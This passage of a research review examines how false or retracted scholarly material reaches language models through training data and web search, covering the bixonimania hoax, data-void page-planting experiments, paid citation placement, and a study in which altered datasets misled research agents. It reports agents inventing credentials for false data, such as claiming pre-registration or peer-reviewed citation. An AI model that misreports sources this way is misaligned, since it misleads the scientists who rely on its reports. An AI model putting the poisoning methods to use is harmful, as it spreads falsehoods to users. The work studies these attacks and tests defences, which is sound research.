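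The pipelines these groups actually used would treat the migraine paper differently. The education corpus would probably exclude it because it is too advanced for schoolchildren, but it could stay in the main FinePDFs corpus, which excludes only spam. Hugging Face dropped EDU-V2 because models trained on its selection did hardly better on tests than models trained on unfiltered text. Ettinger and colleagues describe no quality score for the science PDFs in Olmo 3's main training stage, though they used a higher-quality selection of these PDFs in a much shorter second stage.

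More detailed labels don't solve the problem by themselves. Idahl and colleagues used a model to describe every document in the German corpus by 18 properties, including content quality, educational value, intended audience and commercial bias. Documents labelled as academic research make up 84 per cent of the German-language tokens. None of the properties covers peer review or retraction, and they did not check the labels on this corpus against human judgement. The commercial bias label might flag the migraine paper if it read like an advertisement, but a careful forger would avoid writing it that way.

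### Mixing topics and repeating favoured text

After filtering, developers decide how much text to take from each source and topic. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and used the results to predict the best mixture. For web pages, that mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. The tests measure how well a model predicts correct answers to questions about language, mathematics, code and general knowledge. They can show that scientific text is useful overall, but not that any particular paper is right.

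Some text then appears in the training data more than once. Ettinger and colleagues ranked the web pages within each topic by quality score and gave higher-ranked pages more copies, up to seven. In their example, the bottom 40 per cent of pages are dropped and the top 5 per cent appear seven times each. Those top pages supply text equal to 35 per cent (0.05 × 7) of the topic's original size. A false page with a very high score would therefore appear seven times, even though deduplication had earlier removed its copies.

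Whole sources can also be upweighted. The arXiv collection held 21.4 billion tokens, but the final mixture contains 50.8 billion arXiv tokens, so the model was trained on the average arXiv text more than twice. When posted, these papers had passed only arXiv's quick moderation, though many later appeared in journals. The science PDFs were not upweighted overall, as the mixture uses 805 billion of their 972 billion tokens.

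A model is more likely to memorize a passage that is repeated in its training data, but this doesn't establish how many documents it takes for a model to learn a false claim. Researchers have tested that by deliberately poisoning models.

### Papers that a model has cleaned and rewritten

Qin and colleagues found that raw scientific text barely improved their models, even after ordinary filtering. They suspected that papers leave out too many steps for a model to follow. They therefore had language models edit the text for Darwin-Science, a corpus of about 900 billion tokens from books and papers.

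OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B first cleaned the documents in pieces of 1,024 characters. Under the heading "Always Preserve Academic and Educational Content", its prompt instructs it to keep formulas, tables, exercises and in-text citations. The prompt also instructs it to delete publisher details, revision histories, authors' affiliations, page headers and footers, web addresses and reference lists. A citation such as "(Smith, 2020)" therefore stays in the text without the entry that identifies Smith's article.

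Deleting addresses and reference lists is reasonable if the aim is to teach a model chemistry, since they contain very little of it. But an investigator would use the deleted parts, which in the migraine paper include the nonexistent institute and the references to the owner's other uploads. Without reference lists, nobody can search the cleaned corpus for invented references. The cleaning model also processed only a paragraph or two at a time, so it could not detect that a paper's results contradicted its methods.

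A larger model, Qwen3-235B, then rewrote 21.5 million of the papers, spelling out missing steps in the reasoning, explaining technical terms and adding analogies. Together the two stages raised the average test score by 1.36 points, of which 0.98 came from the rewriting. Rewriting a fabricated trial in this way would make its explanation of why the powder works clearer. Medicine is the largest subject, with 39 per cent of the papers' tokens.

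### Why a retraction notice may not travel with the text

A journal that retracts an article normally publishes a notice, marks the article's web page and often stamps "RETRACTED" on every page of the PDF. Any of these can be lost when the article is added to a corpus.

The simplest reason a corpus misses a retraction is that the papers were collected before it happened. Olmo 3's arXiv papers come from a collection that stopped in April 2023, so it can't include anything that happened to them afterwards. The crawler may also have picked up a copy from ResearchGate or a personal website, where nobody has marked it as retracted. Even when the corpus includes the retraction notice, the notice is usually a separate document, and the model has to connect it to the article through a title or DOI. Qin and colleagues' prompt deletes many of the details that would help the model do this.

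Even if the crawler found the stamped PDF, cleaning could remove the stamp. The word "RETRACTED" at the top of every page is the sort of repeated line that Hugging Face's software deletes. Deduplication could also remove the stamped version, because it is almost identical to the unstamped one and only one will remain. For web pages, Ettinger and colleagues kept the version that the crawler had collected most recently. That helps if the most recent version is the journal's corrected page, but not if it is an old copy that the crawler collected later from another site.

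The German corpus handles withdrawn documents differently because Idahl and colleagues released an index of web addresses and labels instead of the texts. Anyone who wants the texts has to download them again from the live web, so a paper drops out once its host removes it. But in August 2026, Idahl and colleagues could still download only 36 per cent of a sample of web pages and 40 per cent of a sample of PDFs, and most of the missing documents had presumably not been withdrawn because of problems with their content.

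News of some retractions evidently reached all three models in Thelwall's test during training. The models identified fewer than one in five of the retracted articles, but this was still much better than guessing. Given titles and abstracts of ordinary articles from eight MDPI journals, the same models wrongly called an article retracted in 28 answers and correctly said it was not retracted in 48,803. All three also identified the same 14 retracted articles. If each model had guessed independently at its own rate, the expected overlap would have been about 0.5 articles.

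Three of the MDPI articles in the comparison set turned out to be retracted, and their titles began with the word "RETRACTED". Given the full text, the models identified them in eight of nine attempts. Three articles are too few for a reliable rate, but the models did much better when the label was attached to the text than when they had to remember it.

The models also couldn't make up for a missing retraction notice by judging the article itself. Thelwall asked them whether the MDPI papers contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 flagged about 97 per cent or more of the papers in every journal, too many to pick out the few that deserve retraction. A small manual check found that some of the supposed errors were trivial or not errors at all.

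### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a technique that does not exist, has passed from scholarly papers into commercial models. In November 2022, a Russian chemist using a pseudonym pointed out on PubPeer that a paper about waste water contained the phrase. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates suspicious papers, then found it in several others, most with authors in Iran. The waste-water paper also matched a Telegram advertisement selling authorship, which suggests a paper mill was involved.

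Magazinov suspected that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a scanning error. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" appears directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the next column, and software that reads straight across the page joins them. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the error to two scanned papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also found a likely second source in translation from Farsi, where the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a translator could easily mistranslate "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, as "vegetative electron microscopy". The phrase appeared in English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019.

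Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the false phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers and looking at how they continued the text. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024. They compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

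The completions are good evidence that the models had learned the phrase, but how they learned it is less certain. GPT-3 was trained on Common Crawl and the two earlier models were not, but GPT-3 is also far larger, and larger models memorize more rare phrases. The faulty scans and the mistranslated papers could both have been online when developers collected the data, so the test can't show which of them a model learned from. The test also used snippets chosen to elicit the phrase, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot would mention the technique when asked about microscopes.

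The evidence that chatbots introduced the phrase into the later papers is weaker. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase, and it had become more common in the 2020s. Some authors may have used a language model, while others may have copied the wording from an earlier paper or made the same translation mistake.

Publishers were slow to correct the phrase. Springer Nature retracted the waste-water paper in 2024 over several concerns, including compromised peer review. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in one of its journal papers as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction.

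A keyword filter could easily remove the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from a corpus, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that it would also remove articles explaining the mistake. The phrase stands out because no competent author would write it. An ordinary false claim, such as that a mineral powder shortens migraines, would be harder to find because it looks like thousands of true sentences about other treatments.

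### What closed laboratories keep secret

Snoswell and colleagues had to infer where the phrase came from because OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data. For most commercial models, outsiders don't know which repositories and journals supplied the papers, what kinds of text the quality classifiers score highly, how often developers repeat favoured sources, or whether anyone checks the corpus against a database of retractions.

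Commercial developers may handle scholarly documents better than the open projects do. A company with enough money could license articles directly from publishers, with the journal's name and later corrections attached to each file. Commercial practice could also be much the same, since the open projects borrow freely from one another and commercial developers can read their papers too. Completion tests like the one Snoswell and colleagues ran can reveal an error that somebody already suspects, but they can't produce a list of the papers a model has learned from.

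## How AI systems retrieve and cite scholarly sources

Retrieval is easier to study than training because a chatbot that searches the web usually links to what it found. Since 2024, several groups have published false claims, asked chatbots about them and checked whether the answers cited their pages. The chatbots often cited a single unreviewed page when nobody else had written about the subject. There is much weaker evidence that looking like a scholarly paper makes a page more likely to be cited.

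### From a question to an answer with links

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the mineral powder helps with migraines. The system first decides whether to search. If it searches, a language model rewrites the question as one or more search queries, for instance by adding the mineral's chemical name or the words "clinical trial". The system could favour better evidence here by searching for systematic reviews, although a false paper can also carry that label.

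A search engine then looks for matching pages in its index. It can't return a page that its crawler missed or its operator excluded, so admission to the index is the first check on sources. Next, the system ranks the results. A simplified formula for this would be

score = relevance + λ × credibility

where λ sets how much the standing of the source counts. If λ is zero, a false trial and a real one get the same score whenever they match the question equally well. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe ranking software as scoring both relevance and credibility, but AI companies disclose little about how they choose sources.

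The system then selects some of the results and puts all or part of their text into the model's input. If it includes only the abstract of the migraine paper, the model can't detect anything odd in the methods section. Finally, the model writes an answer and attaches links. It could include a warning that a claim comes from one unreviewed source, if the input makes this clear.

A page can drop out at any of these steps. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, analysed 172 ChatGPT answers to difficult research questions and found that the model cited 229 pages and left out 9,358 others it had retrieved. They also distinguish pages that an answer cites from pages whose content it uses without a link and pages it lists as sources without using. Somebody who checks only the links will miss the unlinked pages and overestimate the influence of those listed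 but not used.

An AI system can recommend a retracted paper even when the user asks for trustworthy research. For *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (2026), McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by the former Cornell food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant study and described it as peer-reviewed, but didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in 2017. The paper was relevant and had been peer-reviewed, so a system can be right about both and still recommend a paper it shouldn't. This was a single exchange, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

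Tools built on scholarly indexes, such as Asta and Consensus, search catalogue records instead of the whole web. A record usually gives the journal, date and citation count, and sometimes a retraction, so these tools have more information about a source than a general search engine. They also leave out most blogs and shop pages. But preprint servers and predatory journals can get into many of the same catalogues, and in Hammer's test of retracted papers, the specialised tools did no better than general chatbots. Limiting the search to documents that look like research is a disadvantage if users assume that somebody has checked them.

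### Bixonimania, a disease invented for students

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, was teaching students where language models get their information and wanted an example they could follow from beginning to end. She made up a condition called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she gave it a university and a named researcher because she expected these to count for more than a company. She consulted doctors and patients to limit harm, and Upworthy reports that she worked closely with an ethics consultant.

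Her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium in March 2024. On 26 April they uploaded a preprint to Preprints.org about detecting the disease with machine learning. A second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and described a randomised trial of blue light.

The team left plenty of signs that none of this was real. The name bixonimania ends in "-mania", which doctors use for psychiatric conditions, not skin conditions. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and the university does not exist. According to the methods section of the second preprint, the researchers recruited "fifty made-up individuals". The listed funders include the University of Fellowship of the Ring and a Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, which supported the work for its "advanced trickery". Three of the nine references have bixonimania in their titles,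 and two of those are dated 2023, the year before the word appeared online.

The abstract is much less obviously a joke. It follows the usual format, reporting fifty participants, four weeks of exposure and a significant result (p < 0.001). A specialist would notice that the "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and that the skin types are Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. A general reader, or software that only matches words, would probably miss these errors. A reader or search tool that stops at the abstract would not reach the plainest admissions, which come later in the paper.

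According to a *Nature* report summarised in Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were replies to questions that named the disease, and others were replies to questions about blue light and discoloured eyelids.

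Osmanovic Thunström also tried describing only the symptoms to the chatbot. It first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she said that she wasn't in pain, spent a lot of time at a screen and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses, it suggested other conditions and eventually bixonimania. This is less alarming than an immediate diagnosis, but a worried patient could easily have the same conversation.

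The disease then entered the medical literature. On 27 November 2024 the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. In a paragraph on screen time, the authors call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and say that research on its mechanism is under way. They cite the second preprint by its full title, which describes the trial as having an "r-BS design". The rest of the article is about real patients, and the sentence about bixonimania would look ordinary to anyone who didn't check the reference.

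*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. *Nature* published its report on 7 April, and three days later Preprints.org withdrew Izgubljenovic and colleagues' preprint, which had been online for 23 months, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the *Nature* report. By then a search for the word would also have returned news stories about the hoax, so chatbots no longer had to detect the hoax themselves.

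### Whether the chatbots had searched or remembered

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training works. She told Scientific American that most language models learn from Common Crawl and that she had expected some filter to keep the preprints out. But at least the early answers seem to have come from web search rather than training. The first blog post was only weeks old in April 2024, and developers take months to collect text, filter it and train a model. Copilot was also built around Microsoft's search engine.

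The blog posts were the only source until the first preprint appeared on 26 April, so earlier chatbot answers could not have drawn on it or on the second preprint, which followed in May. The best-known quotations from the experiment may therefore show chatbots repeating a blog, which would make them weaker evidence about scholarly papers than most retellings suggest.

The later answers are harder to explain because models released in 2025 could have learned the word in training, but many could also have found the preprints and the *Cureus* article by searching. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made the models more likely to treat the disease as real because it came from a peer-reviewed journal. That is plausible, but nobody compared answers from before and after the article's publication under the same conditions.

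A few extra tests would have separated the explanations:

| Test | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Ask a model with search turned off | Whether the claim is in its parameters |
| Ask a model trained before March 2024, with search turned on | Whether searching alone is enough |
| Put a second invented disease in blog posts only | Whether the preprints made any difference |
| Ask about a third invented disease that nobody has published | How often models make up an explanation from the name |

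The last test matters because chatbots sometimes explain a meaningless term as if it were real. Gemini's answer linked the disease to blue light, a detail it was very unlikely to produce from the name alone. This is good evidence that the answer drew on something the team wrote, unless the person asking had already mentioned blue light. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine gives the number of questions or the share of answers that treated the disease as real, so the experiment shows that chatbots can make this mistake but not how often they do.

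### One page in a data void

Bixonimania was a data void, a search topic on which little or no reliable material exists. Researchers first described the problem in ordinary search engines. A person can sometimes recognise a void when the results page shows a few blogs but no hospital or newspaper sites. A chatbot turns the same results into fluent paragraphs, so the reader may not notice how little evidence supports them.

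Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi ran a controlled experiment, which the bixonimania case lacked. They wrote 90 short false claims and kept 56 after checking that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them. They built each claim around a recent event, a new term, an outdated term, an unfamiliar name for a familiar idea, or a conspiracy theory. One claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red.

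For each claim, the researchers had ChatGPT write one web page of 700 to 1,000 words. The pages included invented details found nowhere else, such as a study by a nonexistent Professor Benji Nato, so the researchers could tell when an answer had drawn on them. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 answers.

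The planted page had some effect on 156 of the answers, or 31 per cent. In 144 of these the model cited the page, in five it used the content without a link, and in seven it only listed the address. Where the researchers had put the page mattered most:

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website more than six years old (20 pages) | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| A new site that the researchers had submitted to Google (21 pages) | 14% | 43% | 30% |
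| A new site that they left for search engines to find (15 pages) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the last group, the overall rate rises to 42.3 per cent. The three models had similar average rates, but the website's age affected Gemini's rate much more than ChatGPT's. Rates also varied widely by topic. The models cited the planted page in eight of nine answers about a fictional hair tool that was said to cure headaches and to have been shown at a trade fair. They never mentioned the page about a fictional spice.

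These rates include answers that cited the page but doubted it, so they do not measure how often the models endorsed a false claim. The researchers found a warning or some hedging in 40 (26.8 per cent) of the 149 answers that cited or used planted content. The other 109 answers, 22 per cent of all 504, give a better estimate of how often a user would have received the false material without any caution.

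Asking sceptical questions gave users little protection. It lowered the success rate only slightly, and the researchers could not rule out chance. It made warnings more common, but even then only 54 per cent of ChatGPT's affected answers and 29 per cent of Gemini's included one. When the question included more phrases from the planted page, the success rate rose to between 38 and 39 per cent for all three models. People who have just read a persuasive post tend to use its vocabulary, so they may be more likely to find the page behind it.

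The pages in this study were ordinary web pages with no DOI, repository record or entry in a scholarly index. The results show that the migraine paper wouldn't need any of these to reach a chatbot's answer, but they don't show whether having them would help. The researchers did not test specialised research tools.

A repository could make a paper easier to find because its site is old and already indexed by search engines. In this respect, a Zenodo upload resembles the first row of the table. But if Zenodo has hidden the upload from search engines, it may be as hard to find as the pages in the last row, except with tools that use its metadata.

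The wording of the question matters even more. Guerra and colleagues tested only questions that named the false claim or used its special terms, and they explicitly excluded broad ones such as which supplements are safe for children. Their results apply to a user who asks about the powder by name, especially if it has an unusual brand name. If a user asks only what helps with migraines, the false paper has to compete with thousands of real ones. Nobody has shown that a single page would influence answers to such broad questions nearly as much.

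### A made-up concept on ten search tools

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, looked at which websites AI search tools already cite and then published on those websites. They asked each of ten tools 120 questions. Four of the tools mainly serve the English-language web and six the Chinese-language web. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. Depending on the tool, the 20 most cited sites received between 20.5 and 70.8 per cent of the citations.

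The team then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited sites. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both, and 18 published posts within minutes or with no visible review. Liu and colleagues describe a citation-governance gap, in which an AI company decides to keep citing a site, but a different company decides who may publish there and may let in almost anyone.

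To see whether the gap mattered, the researchers invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and wrote about it on these platforms. Eight of the ten tools cited their posts within seven days. The quickest took 24 hours and the slowest more than five days. The eight included all four of the English-web tools, according to *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), a report for Search Engine Journal.

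The report also says that the team's other topics mostly failed to get into answers. This fits the idea of a data void, since a concept that nobody else has written about has no competing sources. It also limits what can be concluded from the result. Liu and colleagues write that they don't claim to be able to reliably manipulate arbitrary answers or recommendations.

The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. The team compared five pairs of similar topics on which little other material existed. For each pair, it published articles about one topic on sites that AI tools often cite and articles about the other on sites they seldom cite. Articles on the often-cited sites appeared in AI answers sooner. On the seldom-cited sites, the best result took 20 posts, and a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week even after 40. An author who wants to reach AI answers would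 therefore gain more from one upload to an often-cited site than from dozens to a seldom-cited one.

It is unclear whether a research repository is the right site. Repositories fit the description of a citation-governance gap well, because they have a good reputation and let almost anyone publish. But the 120 questions were about products, software, news, and personal experience or opinion. None of these categories requires scientific evidence, so the figures do not measure how often AI tools cite Zenodo or a preprint server in answer to medical questions.

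### Paid placement in AI answers

Businesses already sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing pages so that AI systems cite them. The consulting firm that uploaded its marketing white paper to Zenodo wanted the same result. Liu and colleagues bought one such service for 14 dollars and asked the seller to promote an invented research topic. The seller had posted about it on five platforms within 28 minutes, and made 13 posts in all. Within an hour, one AI search tool had cited a post and repeated details that it had never given before the purchase. This single order shows that the service can work, but it doesn't show how often it does.

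*GEOHunter* (2026) examines a commercial network that does this on a larger scale. The network's accounts have almost no followers, so they don't depend on human readers. They publish on platforms that AI systems already search, and the cited accounts are concentrated on a platform owned by the company that runs the AI system. The study found that the service works less consistently than sellers advertise, and could not explain why some product categories were easier to influence than others.

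After a broadcast in March 2026, the network published fewer "best of" rankings and more pages in other formats, such as answers to buyers' questions. A filter that looked for rankings would have become much less useful within weeks. The network's posting pattern changed less. It still used template titles, published posts for the same client within the same week, and copied articles across platforms, often within the hour. Regular uploads also exposed the 1,655 fabricated papers on Zenodo.

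Many researchers test AI answers by checking whether the cited page supports the sentence next to the link. *GEOHunter* also points out that an answer that faithfully repeats a planted page passes this test. An answer that cited the migraine paper would pass too, because the paper does report that the powder halves the length of migraines.

### Whether scholarly form persuades a model

Most experiments so far have tested whether AI systems find a page, rather than how they weigh it against other sources. Wan, Wallace and Klein studied the second question in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), using disputed questions and real web pages that argued for opposite answers. The models mostly followed the page that was more relevant to the question and largely ignored features that people tend to look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

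If that still holds, a reference list would do little for the migraine paper at this stage, and a title that repeats the user's question would do more. Citing real studies would also give a careful rebuttal no advantage over the false paper. However, the models in that experiment are now several generations old, and later findings are more mixed.

Guerra and colleagues examined which of 15 web page features were associated with retrieval and citation by ChatGPT. They used questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure questions that a model usually can't answer without searching. For each feature, they estimated an odds ratio, holding the other 14 constant. Pages with a feature had better odds of retrieval or citation if the ratio was above 1 and worse odds if it was below 1. The table shows the ratios for features related to scholarly form.

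| Feature of the page | Odds ratio for retrieval | Odds ratio for citation after retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics near the top | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| References in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Summary at the top | No clear effect | 1.32 |
| Named author or organisation, with date and contact details | 0.88 | No clear effect |
| Quotation from an expert | 0.87 | No clear effect |
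| Authoritative tone | No clear effect | 0.75 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |

A research paper normally has all of the first four. The effects are modest in practice, because ChatGPT cited only about 2.4 per cent of the pages it had retrieved. Accurate technical terms would raise a page's chance of being cited from that level to about 4 per cent. References in the text helped somewhat less.

More worryingly, a page with a named author, an affiliation and a date had slightly lower odds of being retrieved than one without, and no clear advantage in being cited. A careful reader would use these details to find out who was behind a claim. They can't prove much, since the bixonimania preprints had named authors and a university, but a system that ignored them would miss the difference between a real hospital and an invented institute.

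These are correlations, and the questions may explain some of them. BrowseComp includes puzzles about the yellow cards and substitutions in a particular football match, for example. The answer to such a question is probably in a table of match statistics, which would make numbers look helpful and fluent prose look harmful. Technical terms may help simply because they match the words of the search, which would agree with the earlier finding about relevance. Medical questions might give a different pattern.

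The planted pages provided a more direct test. Guerra and colleagues gave 46 of the 56 pages five features that seemed likely to help: technical terms, statistics, references, an early summary and a note on safety or limitations. The other ten pages had none of these features. The two groups did about equally well, and the analysis ruled out a doubling or halving of the odds, though not a smaller effect. Looking like research gives a page little advantage when there are no other pages on the subject. Scholarly features could still matter where sources compete. Guerra and colleagues cite earlier work by Aggarwal and colleagues, who coined the term generative engine optimisation and found that adding citations could raise the visibility of a fifth-ranked page by up to 115 per cent.

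The clearest sign that format affects which claims language models accept comes from medicine. Omar and colleagues (2026) gave models false medical statements in different settings and found that the models accepted them much more often in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media posts. Discharge notes have the same kind of professional style as journal articles. However, the false statements differed as well as the format. The notes were genuine records with one invented recommendation added, while the posts contained common health myths that may have been debunked many times in the models' training data. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to put the same false statement in both.

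A similar experiment could be run on papers. Researchers could write one harmless false claim as a blog post, a preprint with a DOI and an article in journal style, keep the wording of the main finding the same, and include equally relevant competing pages in the model's input. They could then add or remove the DOI, the journal's name and the reference list one at a time. The bixonimania team changed all of these at once, and the data-void study had no DOIs or journals to change. The two preprints do show that scholarly style can still convince readers when the content is absurd, since a reader who believed the abstract would have had to ignore a trial on made-up people. At least three dermatologists missed or overlooked the made-up trial, so this weakness is not limited to machines.

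## Deliberate poisoning through papers and datasets

Data poisoning means planting false or altered material so that an AI system learns from it or retrieves it. Companies have long misled human readers in similar ways. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) cite a 1969 document in which the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". In later cases involving drugs and pesticides, companies designed studies, had professional writers draft the papers, recruited academics as the named authors and hid their own role. This was expensive. The researchers asked whether someone could now get a similar result by uploading one altered dataset and waiting for honest scientists' AI systems to find it.

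### Attackers and their aims

A company might want customers to trust a product or regulators to doubt a risk, and a government might want foreigners to accept its account of a war. Either can try to influence an AI system's answers without access to the system, by posting a document or dataset on a public site. The attacker controls the content, title and description of what it posts, but not the model, the user's question or the other sources on the subject.

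To affect retrieval, an attacker's material has to turn up when somebody asks about the subject. This can work within days, as the tests with invented concepts showed. To affect training, the material has to be collected by a developer's crawler and pass its filters. The attacker may wait a year or more and never learn whether it did, but the effect of a successful attack would remain after the page was removed.

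### One altered dataset on each of five topics

Gyevnár and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested retrieval. They took genuine data on five topics and made two false versions for each topic, supporting opposite conclusions. For each version, they changed or added data and wrote a description that argued for the false result.

| Topic | The two false claims | Where the data appeared |
|---|---|---|
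| Hiring discrimination | The gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants has grown, or shrunk, since 2021 | Kaggle |
| Fertility in Europe | Rising, or falling, immigration is driving the decline in fertility | GitHub |
| Generative AI and motivation | Using AI on one task makes people more, or less, motivated for the next | OSF |
| Traffic stops in Philadelphia | The rate at which police stop Black drivers has fallen, or risen, since 2018 | OSF |
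| Driverless cars | They are more, or less, likely than human drivers to have a serious accident | Hugging Face |

The researchers then gave questions on these topics to three research agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). Research agents are programs that use a language model to plan a task, search for material, run code and write up the results. One member of the team altered the data and another wrote the questions independently. None of the questions mentioned a particular dataset. Each came in three forms: a neutral sentence, a longer version with some guidance on methods, and a detailed request for critical analysis. The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 450 runs (3 agents × 5 topics × 2 false versions × 3 forms × 5 repeats).

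The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84.22 per cent of the 450 runs. The attack fully succeeded in 49.56 per cent of runs, where false material reached the write-up without any warning. It partly succeeded in another 9.78 per cent, where the agent used the false material but mentioned limitations or noticed something wrong. The agents flagged a problem with the data in only 27 runs (6 per cent). They blamed a mistake in the methods in 23 of those and recognised deliberate tampering in the other four.

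The share of runs that ended in a false conclusion with no warning may be lower than the headline figure of 49.56 per cent, because the scoring rule counts a run as a full success if false figures appear in the statistics, even if the agent doesn't base its conclusion on them. A language model did the scoring, but its scores agreed well with the labels a researcher gave 45 of the runs by hand.

The agents differed considerably:

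| Agent | Attack fully succeeded | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |

The rate of full success also varied by topic, from 35.6 per cent for driverless cars to 68.9 per cent for AI and motivation. Fertility had the second-lowest rate. Gyevnár and colleagues note that some questions about driverless cars and fertility told the agent to look for unfair comparisons or disputed causes. Research on AI and motivation is also new and unsettled, so the models were probably less predisposed to a particular answer. The choice of website could explain part of the difference too, since only two of the topics shared one. The differences between topics remained after the researchers adjusted for the share of other datasets that each run retrieved, but this doesn't fully separate the effect of a topic from that of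 the site that hosted its data.

The direction of the false data made no measurable difference. The attack succeeded at least partly in 58.22 per cent of runs with one set of false versions and 60.44 per cent with the opposite set. An attacker could apparently choose either conclusion, at least on questions as contested as these.

### Why critical questions helped

Asking for critical analysis made the attack less successful. The share of runs with a false conclusion fell from 61.33 per cent with the neutral sentence to 26.67 per cent with the most detailed request for critical analysis. But the agents did not become clearly better at spotting the false data. They flagged it in 3.33 per cent of runs with the neutral sentence, 8.67 per cent with the middle version and 6 per cent with the most detailed request, and these differences are small enough to be chance.

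The critical questions helped mainly because the agents used the altered dataset less often. In some runs, the agent's search terms were too broad or too narrow, so it never found the dataset. In others, the agent decided that the data was unsuitable for answering a question about causes. Occasionally it rejected the dataset because nobody had peer-reviewed it, which was the only reason related to the source's credibility.

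Some agents claimed credentials for the false data that it didn't have. One wrote that the researchers behind the dataset had pre-registered their study, meaning they had published their plan before collecting the data. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed article cited the altered dataset, when the article had cited the original. Agents also criticised the genuine dataset's methods, based on complaints the attacker had put in the false description. To a scientist reading these reports, the false data would have looked better supported than it did on its own web page.

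### Private datasets that looked public

Gyevnár and colleagues kept every altered dataset private to avoid spreading false data. They built a search tool that covered all four websites and logged in with their own account. When a site's reply marked a dataset as private, the tool changed the label to public before passing the reply to the agent. The researchers found no sign in the agents' logs that any agent had detected this.

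The researchers told the agents to try this tool before searching the wider web, which may have raised the retrieval rate. The tool did return many genuine datasets alongside the false one, so the agent had to choose between them. The researchers also ran a few checks without the instruction, and the agents still looked for datasets with their ordinary tools. But this does not show that they would find a new upload through a general search engine. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, pages on new websites that nobody had submitted to Google never influenced an answer. The 84.22 per cent figure is best read as the rate for agents that search the repositories directly.

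The datasets were private, so no moderator, other user or owner of the original data had a chance to challenge them. No scientist outside the team reviewed the agents' reports for publication either. A criminologist might have known that the original Philadelphia data ended in 2018 and asked where the next six years came from. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent would write a false report, but not whether that report would enter the literature.

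All five topics concern society or technology, and all the data was in tables. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that false data may influence models less in medicine or physics, because models may have firmer expectations there. They add that tampering in those fields might be harder to notice, because understanding the data takes more expertise.

### A persona and a provenance audit

The researchers then tested two defences in another 450 runs, using the neutral questions. The first was a scientist persona, a set of standing instructions that described the agent as honest, rigorous and critical. The second added a provenance audit, in which the agent checked where the data came from and whether it was plausible. The audit had five parts:

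- whether credible papers had used the dataset;
- how many downloads, stars or citations it had;
- whether simple statistics revealed anything odd;
- whether it agreed with other datasets on the subject;
- whether somebody might have altered it on purpose.

The agent combined the results into an overall risk rating.

| Condition | Agent used the altered data | False material reached the report, with or without a warning | Agent flagged a problem |
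|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Persona | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Persona and audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

The attack still fully succeeded in 16.67 per cent of runs with the persona alone, but in none of the 150 runs with the audit. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.5 per cent.

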